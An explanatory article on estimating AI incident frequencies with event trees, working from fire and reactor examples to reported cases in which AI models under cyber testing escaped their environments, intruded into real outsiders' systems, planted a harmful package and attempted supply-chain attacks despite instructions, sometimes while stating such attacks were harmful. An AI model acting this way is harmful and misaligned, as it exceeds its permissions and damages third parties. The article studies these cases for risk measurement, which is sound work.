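# Estimating the frequency of AI incidents with event trees

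## What an event tree is and how it gives a frequency

An event tree is a diagram of what can follow from a single mishap. It branches at each point where matters can get better or worse, and ends in a set of outcomes, each with its own frequency. Engineers have traditionally used event trees in nuclear and chemical plants to estimate how often accidents happen when they are too rare to count. More recently, researchers have proposed the same method for AI incidents, which are events where the behaviour or use of an AI system causes harm or unauthorised effects in the world.

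An event tree starts with an initiating event, the first departure from normal operation, which can begin a sequence towards harm. Examples are a cooling pipe breaking or a fire starting. The analyst then asks a series of questions in roughly the order they would come up, such as whether the fire spreads and whether the sprinklers put it out. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Event Tree Analysis* describes a layout with the initiating event on the left, the questions along the top and the outcomes on the right. Most questions have two answers, but some have more. For example, a control valve can open fully, partly or not at all. Each path through the tree is called a sequence, and its outcome is called an end state, such as "fire out in one room" or "building lost".

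Each branch has a probability that is conditional on everything earlier on the path. For example, the probability that the fire brigade comes too late is for fires that have already spread and that the sprinklers have failed to stop, and it may differ a good deal from the probability for fires in general. The UK Ministry of Defence lists independence between events as an assumption of the method. In *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead wrote that the form of the tree does not imply independence, and that dependent events fit into it as long as the analyst defines the dependencies. The NRC's view is sounder because conditional probabilities can account for those dependencies.

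### The formula

The frequency of a sequence is the product of the numbers along it:

F = f × (product of the e_i) × (product of the q_j)

F is how often the sequence reaches its end state. The initiating frequency, f, is how often initiating events occur per unit of exposure, and exposure is the amount of activity in which the event could have happened. The natural unit is a year for a building and one reactor running for one year for reactors. For AI it might be a run, meaning one session in which a model works on a task until it stops. Each e_i is the probability that the sequence takes a further step towards harm (an escalation). Each q_j is the probability that an interruption fails, whether it comes from a safeguard, a person or the system itself. The subscripts number the steps.

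The e's and q's enter the calculation in the same way, but keeping them separate is useful because the evidence for each comes from different sources, and because the q's are usually the ones an operator can lower by paying for a better safeguard.

Only f is a frequency; the other factors are probabilities. f is measured in fires per year and has no upper limit, so a large factory might have twelve. The share of fires that spread has no unit and cannot exceed 1. Multiplying fires per year by that share gives spreading fires per year, which is still a frequency. If an analyst mistakenly used a second frequency, such as sprinkler breakdowns per year instead of the probability that the sprinklers fail during a fire, the result would be in units of "per year, per year" and would not be a frequency.

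### A worked example

Take a building in which fires start 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. Of these fires, 0.3 spread beyond the room. The sprinklers fail to stop a spreading fire in 0.05 of cases, and when they fail the fire brigade comes too late in 0.2. So f = 0.1, e₁ = 0.3, q₁ = 0.05 and q₂ = 0.2, and

F = 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0003 a year,

which is about once in 3,300 years. The tree has three other end states, and each frequency follows in the same way. Where a path takes the favourable branch, the analyst uses 1 minus the probability of the unfavourable one.

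| End state | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fire does not spread | 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Fire spreads, sprinklers stop it | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.95 | 0.0285 |
| Sprinklers fail, brigade arrives in time | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.8 | 0.0012 |
| Sprinklers fail, brigade too late, building lost | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.0003 |
| All end states | | 0.1 |

The frequencies of the end states add up to 0.1, the number of fires the calculation began with, because each fire reaches exactly one end state. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends using this sum to check the analysis. The check reveals arithmetic errors and forgotten branches, but it cannot reveal an initiating event that nobody thought of, because the analysis has no tree for it.

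"Once in 3,300 years" means that among 3,300 such buildings about one a year would burn down, or that a single building has a chance of roughly 1.5% over fifty years, if conditions stay the same. Observing this frequency directly would require a very large number of buildings or a very long wait. A fire service could plausibly observe all four inputs, although the late ones need a lot of fires. At these rates, the sprinklers would fail in only about 15 of 1,000 fires. The method is appealing because it replaces one number that is impractical to measure with several that may be measurable.

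Three yes-or-no questions could give eight sequences, but the fire tree has only four. The rest are meaningless, because the sprinklers don't matter if the fire stays in one room. Real trees need the same pruning on a larger scale. The NRC's example is a broken cooling pipe with five safety functions, including shutting the reactor down, cooling the core and keeping the containment building intact. Five yes-or-no questions give 2⁵ = 32 sequences. A variant leaves out shutdown and splits core cooling into an early and a late phase, which again gives 32 sequences, and the analysts cut these to 12. If early cooling fails, the core melts whether or not late cooling works, so they dropped the late cooling question from that path. They also made the pruning easier by putting functions whose failure disables others near the start of the tree.

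When several sequences lead to the same end state, the analyst adds their frequencies. If several initiating events can lead to that end state, each needs its own tree, and the analyst adds the frequencies from all the trees.

### Fault trees and bow-ties

A fault tree works in the opposite direction from an event tree, starting with a failure, such as "the sprinklers do not work", and tracing back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. If a closed valve has a 0.03 probability of disabling the sprinklers and a dead pump has a 0.02 probability, an OR gate gives a failure probability of just under 0.05. A fault tree can supply the probability at a branch of an event tree even when no one has seen the whole system fail.

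A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree around one central event. For the building, that event is the start of a fire. The fault tree, on the left, traces the causes, such as bad wiring or a neglected stove, and the measures that prevent them. The event tree, on the right, traces the consequences and the measures that limit them. In a bow-tie with numbers, the fault tree gives f, the frequency of the central event, and the event tree gives the frequency of each end state.

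### Where the method came from

Event trees became a standard tool through the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers still call WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed a team of about 60 people for three years. They had to estimate the risk because there were no accidents to measure it from. About 50 commercial plants of the relevant type were running in the United States, and no reactor of that type had melted its fuel in some 200 reactor-years of operation.

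The team adapted its event trees from the decision trees used in business analysis. The NRC explained that the team changed the name because reactor safety systems are largely automatic and the sequence contains few decisions. The team used fault trees to calculate the branch probabilities from data on pumps, pipes and valves and from estimates of operator and maintenance errors. It then added up the frequencies of the sequences that ended in a molten core and estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The NRC conceded that nobody could prove the list of sequences complete, though it thought an important omission unlikely.

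Regulators at first tried to do without such a number. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021) that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the NRC, relied on cautious design and several layers of defence. The last layer was the containment building, which was supposed to hold the radioactivity whatever happened inside it. In 1966 experts reviewing two proposed plants recognised that a molten core in a reactor of that size might melt through its vessel and breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, the long-time director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that the nuclear establishment could then no longer claim that even the worst accident would release nothing, and had to argue instead that a severe accident was possible but very improbable.

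That argument requires a probability, and nobody had a credible one. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people, but after polling experts the AEC could say only that the chance was "exceedingly low". In the 1960s a contractor working from sparse operating data found that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow up to two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate from the same period, based partly on data and partly on judgement, ranged from one in a hundred million to one in ten million billion, and the AEC's staff dismissed it as useless. General Electric, a reactor manufacturer, put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when it should at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

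The AEC also faced outside pressure. In 1971 a federal court ordered it to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental impact statements, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted more than judgement to support the claim that the worst accidents were too unlikely to include. Some AEC staff wanted a working tool for regulation, while its leaders, on Wellock's account, largely hoped that a reassuring figure would overshadow the 1957 study. The figures drew fierce criticism when they appeared, but analysts continued to combine event trees with fault trees after the dispute.

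### Why people want the same for AI

Most of the numbers AI developers publish about risk measure what a model can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. Suppose a test shows that a model completes some dangerous task in 60% of attempts. The score doesn't show how often anyone will set the model to that task outside the laboratory, whether existing defences will stop the attempt, or how much damage will follow if they don't. In the formula, the test helps estimate one of the e's but not f or the q's, which are also needed to calculate a frequency.

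Touzet and colleagues show what filling the gaps would involve by sketching an event tree for a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up access). The initiating event is the model's public release without sufficient safeguards. The next questions are whether attackers adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether critical infrastructure is compromised. The end states range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. The first and third questions are escalations and the second is an interruption, so the sketch has the same form as the fire tree. But it has no numbers, and its initiating event is a release, which happens once per model and leads to many attempted attacks. To estimate attacks per year, an analyst would do better to start the tree at an attempted attack.

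The demand is also a legal one. The European Union's AI Act places special obligations on providers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that the Act's accompanying Code of Practice calls on signatories to both model and estimate systemic risks, using "state of the art" methods that it does not define. They find that California's law SB 53 and the safety commitments developers made at the Seoul AI summit also recommend assessing systemic risk but leave the details of the method largely open.

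Jackson and colleagues see no consensus on the state of the art, and they doubt that the nuclear methods carry over unchanged. Analysts can specify and bound the ways a reactor fails, but a general-purpose model works in open-ended settings, where the list of possible failures has no obvious end. This is a serious objection to claiming that a set of trees covers all the risk from a model. It is a weaker objection to a tree for one well-defined kind of incident, because the analyst needs only the paths that lead to that incident and enough evidence to estimate each branch's probability.

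## Counting initiating events and measuring exposure

When an initiating event has already happened a few times, the analyst can in principle estimate f by dividing the number of events by the exposure. For AI incidents the exposure is usually missing, because the news covers intrusions but not uneventful runs. In July 2026, however, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published both numbers for incidents in which a model under test broke into computers that belonged to outsiders.

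### Anthropic's review of its test runs

The incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which developers use to measure a model's hacking ability before release. The model receives a fictional scenario and must retrieve hidden information from another machine. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models had their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its released products.

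On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to review its own transcripts. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it contacted the affected organisations and Irregular, the company that had built the test environments. It published its findings on 30 July.

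The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of them contained an intrusion, and four of the six hit the same company, so they count as three incidents. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which occurred in one further run in January 2026.

| Model | Runs | Outcome | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Access to one company's credentials and several hundred rows of live data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
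| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A harmful software package ran on 15 outside systems, and the model entered a security company's database | The software registry removed the package within about an hour, and the session later timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Access to one company's application | The model concluded that its target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Administrator access to an outside system and to one person's personal information | The run reached its usage limit, after eight failed attempts by the model to quit |

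None of these runs ended because a person was watching and stepped in. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew at the time that the environments were open. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions either. The earliest of the three incidents counted in July dated from April, so the count depended on somebody deciding to search old transcripts. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the July count would probably still have been zero.

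### From a count to a rate

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2.1 per 100,000 runs. If Anthropic could repeat the same period of testing, chance alone might produce one incident or six, so the rate needs an interval around it. Analysts usually obtain one from the Poisson distribution, which applies when events are independent of each other and occur at a constant rate per unit of exposure. If the true rate is λ and the exposure is N, the expected number of events is μ = λN, and the probability of seeing exactly n events is

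P(n) = exp(−μ) × μⁿ / n!

where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. With an expected number of 3, the formula gives only a 22% chance of seeing exactly three incidents. There is a 28% chance of seeing either at most one or at least six.

The 95% interval for the expected number of incidents runs from 0.62, at which there would be a 2.5% chance of three or more incidents, to 8.77, at which there would be a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. Dividing both limits by the 141,006 runs gives about 0.4 to 6.2 incidents per 100,000 runs, a 14-fold range.

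The relative precision of the estimate improves only with the square root of the number of incidents. To get the interval down to about 20% either side of the estimate, Anthropic would need around 100 incidents, which at the observed rate would take 4.7 million runs, compared with the present 141,006. A count of zero can still give an upper limit on the rate if someone reports the exposure. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is reassuring, but METR did not give the number of runs, so the result cannot yet be used to bound a rate.

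### Updating the rate with new counts

The Poisson interval uses only the count and the exposure. An analyst who already has some idea of the rate, for example from similar test environments elsewhere, can add that knowledge in the form of a gamma distribution. This is a curve over the possible values of λ, with a shape that depends on two numbers, a and b, and a mean of a/b. In practice a works like an earlier count of events and b like an earlier exposure. After n new events in N new runs, the updated distribution is again a gamma, with a + n in place of a and b + N in place of b, and its mean is

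(a + n) / (b + N).

The rule is this simple because the two formulas have the same form. The gamma curve is proportional to λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ), and the Poisson probability of the new data is proportional to λⁿ × exp(−Nλ), so multiplying them adds the exponents.

The more imaginary data a prior contains, the more it affects the estimated rate. The rates below are per 100,000 runs, and each row shows the result of updating a prior on Anthropic's three incidents.

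| Prior belief | a | b | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.5 | 0 | undefined | 2.5 |
| Weak belief in a rate of 1 | 0.5 | 50,000 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Strong belief in a rate of 1 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

With almost no prior information, the 95% range is 0.6 to 5.7, close to the Poisson interval. The strong prior hardly moves because it is equivalent to having already seen ten incidents in a million comparable runs. Assuming that much evidence would be hard to defend for AI test environments, so a weak prior is the more honest choice.

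Later counts update the estimate in the same way, provided the underlying rate has not changed. If the next 100,000 runs produced no incident, the mean in the second row would fall from 1.8 to 1.2. But Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and added monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. Future runs without incidents would mostly be evidence about this new setup, so the analyst should start a new count for it and use the old one as a weak prior at most.

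The fourth incident raises the count, but the updated number of runs is not available. Anthropic explains that its July scan relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR, which has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic does not give the set's size where it describes it. Four incidents over the original 141,006 runs would be 2.8 per 100,000, with an interval of 0.8 to 7.3. The real exposure is larger, so the observed rate must be below 2.8. If the missed set held more than about 47,000 runs, the rate would be lower than July's estimate, despite the extra incident.

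### Why incidents are a safer unit than runs

An analyst could also count the affected runs in the July review. Six in 141,006 is 4.3 per 100,000, with a Poisson interval of 1.6 to 9.3. The interval is narrower in relative terms because six is a larger count than three.

That extra precision is false because the four Opus 4.7 runs were repeats of a single evaluation, in which the fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. Every repeat had the same name coincidence and the same open connection, so the four runs are closer to one observation than to four. If incidents are independent but each affects a batch of runs, the standard deviation of the number of affected runs is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared batch sizes. Here that is √(4² + 1² + 1²), or about 4.2, whereas the Poisson model gives √6, or about 2.4. The uncertainty is therefore about 70% of the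 count for the six runs and 58% for the three incidents, so counting incidents gives a more precise rate than counting runs.

Counting incidents doesn't entirely remove the problem, because all four happened in environments from the same company and so aren't independent. Adding up counts from several developers wouldn't give independent events either, since Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that incidents at three developers involved the same testing vendor. The interval of 0.4 to 6.2 is therefore probably too narrow.

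### Which event starts the tree

An intrusion is a late starting point for a tree, because by then somebody has wrongly connected the environment, the model has found the connection, and the model has attacked a real system. The figure of 2.1 per 100,000 runs is the frequency of all three events happening together. It is f, the frequency of the initiating event, in a tree about what follows an intrusion, such as whether anyone detects it in time, but it is F, the frequency of an end state, in a tree that starts with the wrong connection. An analyst who used it as f in the second tree and then multiplied by the probability that the model attacks would count the attack twice.

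If the event tree starts at the wrong connection, the exposure for every later step is the number of runs in wrongly connected environments, because only those runs could have led to an intrusion of this kind. The July post does not give that number. If it was 2,000, then 1.4% of all runs began with the initiating event, and the incident rate among those runs was 150 per 100,000, about 70 times the headline figure. If it was only 200, the incident rate among them was 1,500 per 100,000. Multiplying the share of runs that began with the initiating event by the incident rate among them gives 2.1 per 100,000 in both cases, so the choice of where to divide the tree does not change the overall rate for the past.

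The choice of initiating event matters when safeguards or models change. Better isolation lowers the share of runs with an open connection but not the chance that a model with such a connection goes on to intrude, while a more cautious model lowers only that chance. Anthropic's changing account of the cause illustrates this. In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September, after further analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation, and that they had been reckless in pursuing the task. Both accounts fit into a tree that begins with the wrong connection and treats the model's conduct as an escalation, but neither fits into a tree that begins with the intrusion.

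But the earlier event may be even harder to count. The four incidents involved four different evaluations, but perhaps only one mistake. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports a statement by Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, that the isolation controls were not configured for the tests and that the company corrected the problem the same day. If the initiating event is a vendor's setup error, the count may be one, and the 95% interval for a count of one runs from 0.025 to 5.6, a factor of about 220. Exposure would then be the number of environments or vendors, not runs. A workable compromise is to define the initiating event as the start of a run in a wrongly connected environment. Such runs should be countable from network logs, though each mistake would still produce a batch of them.

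The number of runs is also a rough measure of exposure, because a model that works for 30 hours has far more opportunity to leave its environment than one that finishes in ten minutes. Every run with an intrusion was long. If most of the 141,006 runs were short, incidents per hour of work would be a fairer rate to apply to other tests.

### Why the rate does not carry over to everyday use

The rate of 2.1 per 100,000 applies to test conditions in which the models were told to break into something, had no product safeguards and were falsely told that nothing they could reach was real. Multiplying it by the number of sessions that people run with AI agents would therefore not give a reliable estimate of intrusions in ordinary use. For a service with ten million sessions a day, that calculation would give more than 200 intrusions daily. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary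 use, where nobody is telling the model to attack, and says the safeguards on its released products would add a layer of defence that these tests lacked.

Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but its September scan gives some independent reason to accept it. The scan covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including training sessions and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. At 2.1 per 100,000, they should have contained about 10,000 intrusions. Most of the transcripts probably involved no internet access, so it is fairer to count only the 9.2 million that an automated filter flagged for signs of it, such as web addresses. These should have contained nearly 200 intrusions. The scan found the four known incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. It used Claude as the reviewer and may have missed cases, but it would have had to miss almost all of them for the original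 rate to be right. Dividing four incidents by 481 million, on the other hand, would understate the rate, because a huge number of those sessions had no opportunity for an intrusion.

The rate also differs between models. *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes a later Anthropic test called Siren, which gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened test environments. Mythos 5 misused resources outside the permitted area in 25.8% of scenarios, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the newest models in 0.6% to 1.6%. According to the article, these shares do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use. Still, the gap between Mythos 5 and the newest models from the same developer is at least a factor of 16, which suggests that an f measured on last year's models is a poor guide to next year's. In CBS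 News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, similarly judged the specific problem in the fourth incident less likely in newer models.

Everyday use is not necessarily safer overall. An ordinary agent often holds real passwords and works on real systems with its user's permission, so it can do damage without escaping from anything. Those incidents need their own initiating events and exposure measures.

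### Incident databases

Public collections of incidents are not enough on their own to estimate f in everyday use. The best known are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Their counts are uncertain, and neither includes a measure of exposure, because nobody knows how often people used AI systems over the same period.

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a commercial news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated matters. The page gives the daily number of incidents and hazards as about 10 in one place and about 30 in another, so the numerator alone is uncertain by a factor of three.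 The OECD also replaced its sorting method in November 2024 and is still re-sorting older entries, so any jump around that date may reflect the change in method. The monitor checks new events against existing ones, but the OECD warns that articles appearing more than four days after an event are likely to be entered as a separate event. Anthropic's intrusions made news in July, September and November, so the monitor could easily count them more than once.

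The OECD acknowledges that the monitor captures only a subset of incidents. The size of that subset matters less than whether it stays the same. A recorded count is a product of three things:

recorded count = exposure × true rate × share of incidents that reach the database.

Suppose that over a year the use of AI grows by 50%, the true rate of incidents per use falls by 10%, and the share of incidents that journalists report rises by 60%. The recorded count is then 1.5 × 0.9 × 1.6 = 2.16 times what it was, even though each use became slightly safer. An analyst with only the incident database cannot tell this apart from a real doubling of the rate.

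The reported share is probably small for the kind of intrusion that Anthropic found, since the victims it reached did not know about it. Counts can also be too high, because the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms as well, according to Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Compulsory reporting would help only above the legal thresholds. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 sets its thresholds at death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars of property damage. A breach that affected 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm could fall below both. Databases are more useful for finding out which kinds of initiating event occur and for setting a minimum on how many there have been.

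### Harms with no discrete start

Some harms are hard to count because they don't begin at a particular moment. Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and tested them on ten documented incidents, along with variants of each. The criteria classified five of the incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". They worked well for individually severe incidents with a clear beginning and an identifiable role for AI, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign, but less well for harm that accumulates from many small cases.

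One of the ten incidents was a wave of sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, below the threshold of 4, so Gomez and colleagues assessed the images as one cluster. They report that the cluster passed the severity test, but that it did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's quantified descriptions. An analyst building an event tree could count this episode as one initiating event or as millions, and that choice affects f more than anything the analyst could measure.

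Psychological harm from conversations with chatbots is even harder to count. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This is a prevalence, the number of people in a given state during a given week, but an event tree needs an incidence, the number of people who newly enter that state. When the numbers are stable and the share is small, incidence is roughly prevalence divided by the average duration. A prevalence of 500,000 therefore means 50,000 new cases a week if the state lasts ten weeks on average, or 10,000 if it lasts fifty. Neither figure would measure harm caused by ChatGPT, because some of these people would have had the same symptoms without it. Gomez and colleagues consider the question of whether the symptoms would have occurred anyway unanswerable for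 any individual conversation.

They call such harms "standing conditions" and propose to treat them as banks treat fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and acts when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm, which gives an analyst a discrete event to count. For example, if reports follow a Poisson distribution with a steady average of 100 a week, a week with more than 130 would occur by chance only about once in eleven years, so it would be worth investigating. However, what counts as an event depends partly on the tolerance chosen. A limit of 120 would be crossed by chance about once a year, and a harm that stayed at a high but constant level would never trigger it. The method also requires developers to agree on what they are counting, and Gomez and colleagues say developers do not yet agree.

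### Deliberate misuse

Misuse does have a discrete start, the moment when somebody tries to use a model for harm. Its frequency depends on people's choices, and it helps to split f into two parts:

f = number of actors × attempts per actor per year.

If 200 people a year try to use a model for a certain kind of fraud and each tries five times, f is 1,000 attempts a year. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, also separates the number of actors from the attempts per actor in its models of cyber risk. The two estimates need different evidence, such as police records for the actors and account logs for the attempts. A model can increase the number of actors by making an attack easier for beginners, or increase the attempts per actor by automating the work. Because the two estimates are multiplied, their errors multiply too. If each is known only to within a factor of three,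 f is known to within a factor of about five when the errors are independent, and nine when both lie in the same direction.

An average number of attempts doesn't show how unevenly those attempts are spread across people. The same 1,000 attempts could come from 190 people who try once and ten who try 81 times each. Banning those ten would remove 81% of the attempts. They may well also be more skilled than the others, and so more likely to get past each safeguard. It is therefore better to estimate f separately for each group and give each its own tree. The analyst also needs a rule for what counts as one attempt. METR describes an episode in May 2026 in which attackers systematically probed its public infrastructure and tried without success to reach internal data. METR treats this as one incident, though a log of individual requests would presumably contain many attempts.

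The number of attempts also depends on the safeguards, because people who are blocked can try again. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90% of attempts, and people try again after 80% of those blocks. Each person then makes 3.6 attempts on average, and 36% of people eventually get through. Multiplying the number of attempts from a period with no safeguard by the safeguard's 10% failure rate would underestimate the number of successes by a factor of 3.6.

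## Estimating the chance that an event escalates

The e's are the probabilities of each further step towards harm after an initiating event. The analyst has to choose the steps before estimating their probabilities, and a badly chosen step can ruin the result even when the data for that step are good.

### Choosing the steps

An escalation branch should be a step that must happen for that path to end in harm. It should be observable, so that two people reading the same log would agree on whether it happened. Its probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so the analyst should count how often it happens only among cases that reached that branch.

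Suppose a model in a hacking test has an open internet connection, and the harm is that damaging code gets into outsiders' software. In 100 such runs, the model looks up an outside software project in 40 and submits damaging code to it in 4. The project's reviewer misses such code a quarter of the time. If the branch is "the model submits damaging code", then the chance of reaching the branch is e = 0.04, the chance that harm follows is q = 0.25, and the harm occurs in 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 of runs.

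Suppose the branch is instead "the situation gets worse". One analyst counts the 4 runs. Another counts all 40, since looking for an outside target is arguably worse than not looking for one, and gets 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, which is ten times too high. Collecting more runs wouldn't settle which ones to count. The reviewer's 0.25 applies to submitted code, so it can only follow a branch that ends with submitted code. "The situation gets worse" doesn't define which cases the next probability applies to, so the product isn't the frequency of any defined event.

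### How finely to divide the path

Dividing a step helps when the two halves rest on different evidence or respond to different changes. For example, "The model breaks into an outside network" requires both readiness to attack something the model was not asked to attack and the skill to do it. Evaluators test readiness and skill separately, and training can lower one while the other rises. Dividing a step is also necessary wherever a safeguard can act between the two halves, because otherwise the tree has no place for the safeguard's q.

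But every extra step adds another estimate that can be wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. If a model finishes 30% of its runs and every step is equally hard, it passes each step with probability 96.3%. An analyst who estimated each step at 95% would predict that 19% of runs finish, and one who estimated 98% would predict 52%. When the completion rate for the whole chain has been observed, it is a better input than the product of 32 separate estimates.

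Dividing a path into fine steps can also leave out other real paths. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, sorted models' conduct in an AISI test into stages, one of which was trying to influence the person who reviews a project's code. The models sometimes delivered harmful code without trying this first. Suppose that 20 of 100 runs end in delivery, and that the model tried to influence the reviewer first in only 8 of those 20. A tree that requires this step would put the probability of delivery at 8% instead of 20%. The analyst can add a second path that skips the step or, if no safeguard depends on it, remove the step.

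Repeated steps are also a problem, because an event tree only runs forwards. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates linear paths to harm from non-linear ones, which contain feedback loops and cascades, and recommends traditional risk techniques only for the linear kind. A simple loop still fits into a tree if the branch represents whether the step ever succeeds within a set limit. For example, a model with a 10% chance of success on each of five independent tries has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of succeeding at least once. Feedback between runs is harder to include, because the probability for one run depends on what happened in another.

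### AISI's 122 runs

AISI measured an escalation branch by accident in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the challenge 122 times across seven models to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the developers' classifiers, which are filters that block hacking. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took part, adds that the prompt listed the networks the models could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet.

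On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from a test system. A review of all the runs found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 runs. In the most serious case, a model tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

The branch probability comes from the 10 runs, not from the 19 actions, because one run can contain several actions. The share of affected runs is 10/122, or about 8%. Its interval comes from the binomial distribution, which applies when each of n independent runs either contains the event or doesn't. The probability of exactly k affected runs is

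P(k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × eᵏ × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

With the limits set in the same way as for the Poisson interval, this gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%.

This is the probability that a run contains at least one unsanctioned action against outsiders, given that the internet connection is open, the classifiers are off and one of these seven models is attempting one of these two ranges. It belongs in a tree that starts with an open connection because, unlike the rate from Anthropic's review, it doesn't include the chance that the connection is open. It is not the probability of harm, because the reviewer and other people could still stop what the models had begun.

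The 8% is also an average over very different models. AISI gives the number of runs for two of them, and subtracting those from the total gives the number for the rest.

| Model | Affected runs | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

AISI could have expected about 26 of 122 runs to be affected if it had used only Mythos 5, and three or four if it had used only GPT-5.6 Sol. An analyst should therefore use the figure for the model being assessed, even though its interval is wider.

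Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left instructions and material online that later agents found and used, and AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity. A mistake in the prompt also led the agents in several runs to wrongly conclude that they could not solve the task within its limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards such behaviour, although some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed. Ideally the analyst would estimate e separately for runs with and without the mistake.

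Asking a model what it would do cannot replace observing what it does. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the moment before the most serious attack in a simulation. It added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, all indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. When asked, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would be harmful and out of scope once about four pieces had been added. But when it resumed the task, it continued attacking in every sample, even with all 16. With an added section instructing it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. A branch probability based on the model's answers would have been badly wrong, so branches should describe actions, not beliefs or intentions.

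### Tests of other branches

In September AISI published results for a later step in the same kind of sequence. Souly and colleagues used other language models to simulate difficult hacking tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be enabled. They ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, again without classifiers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

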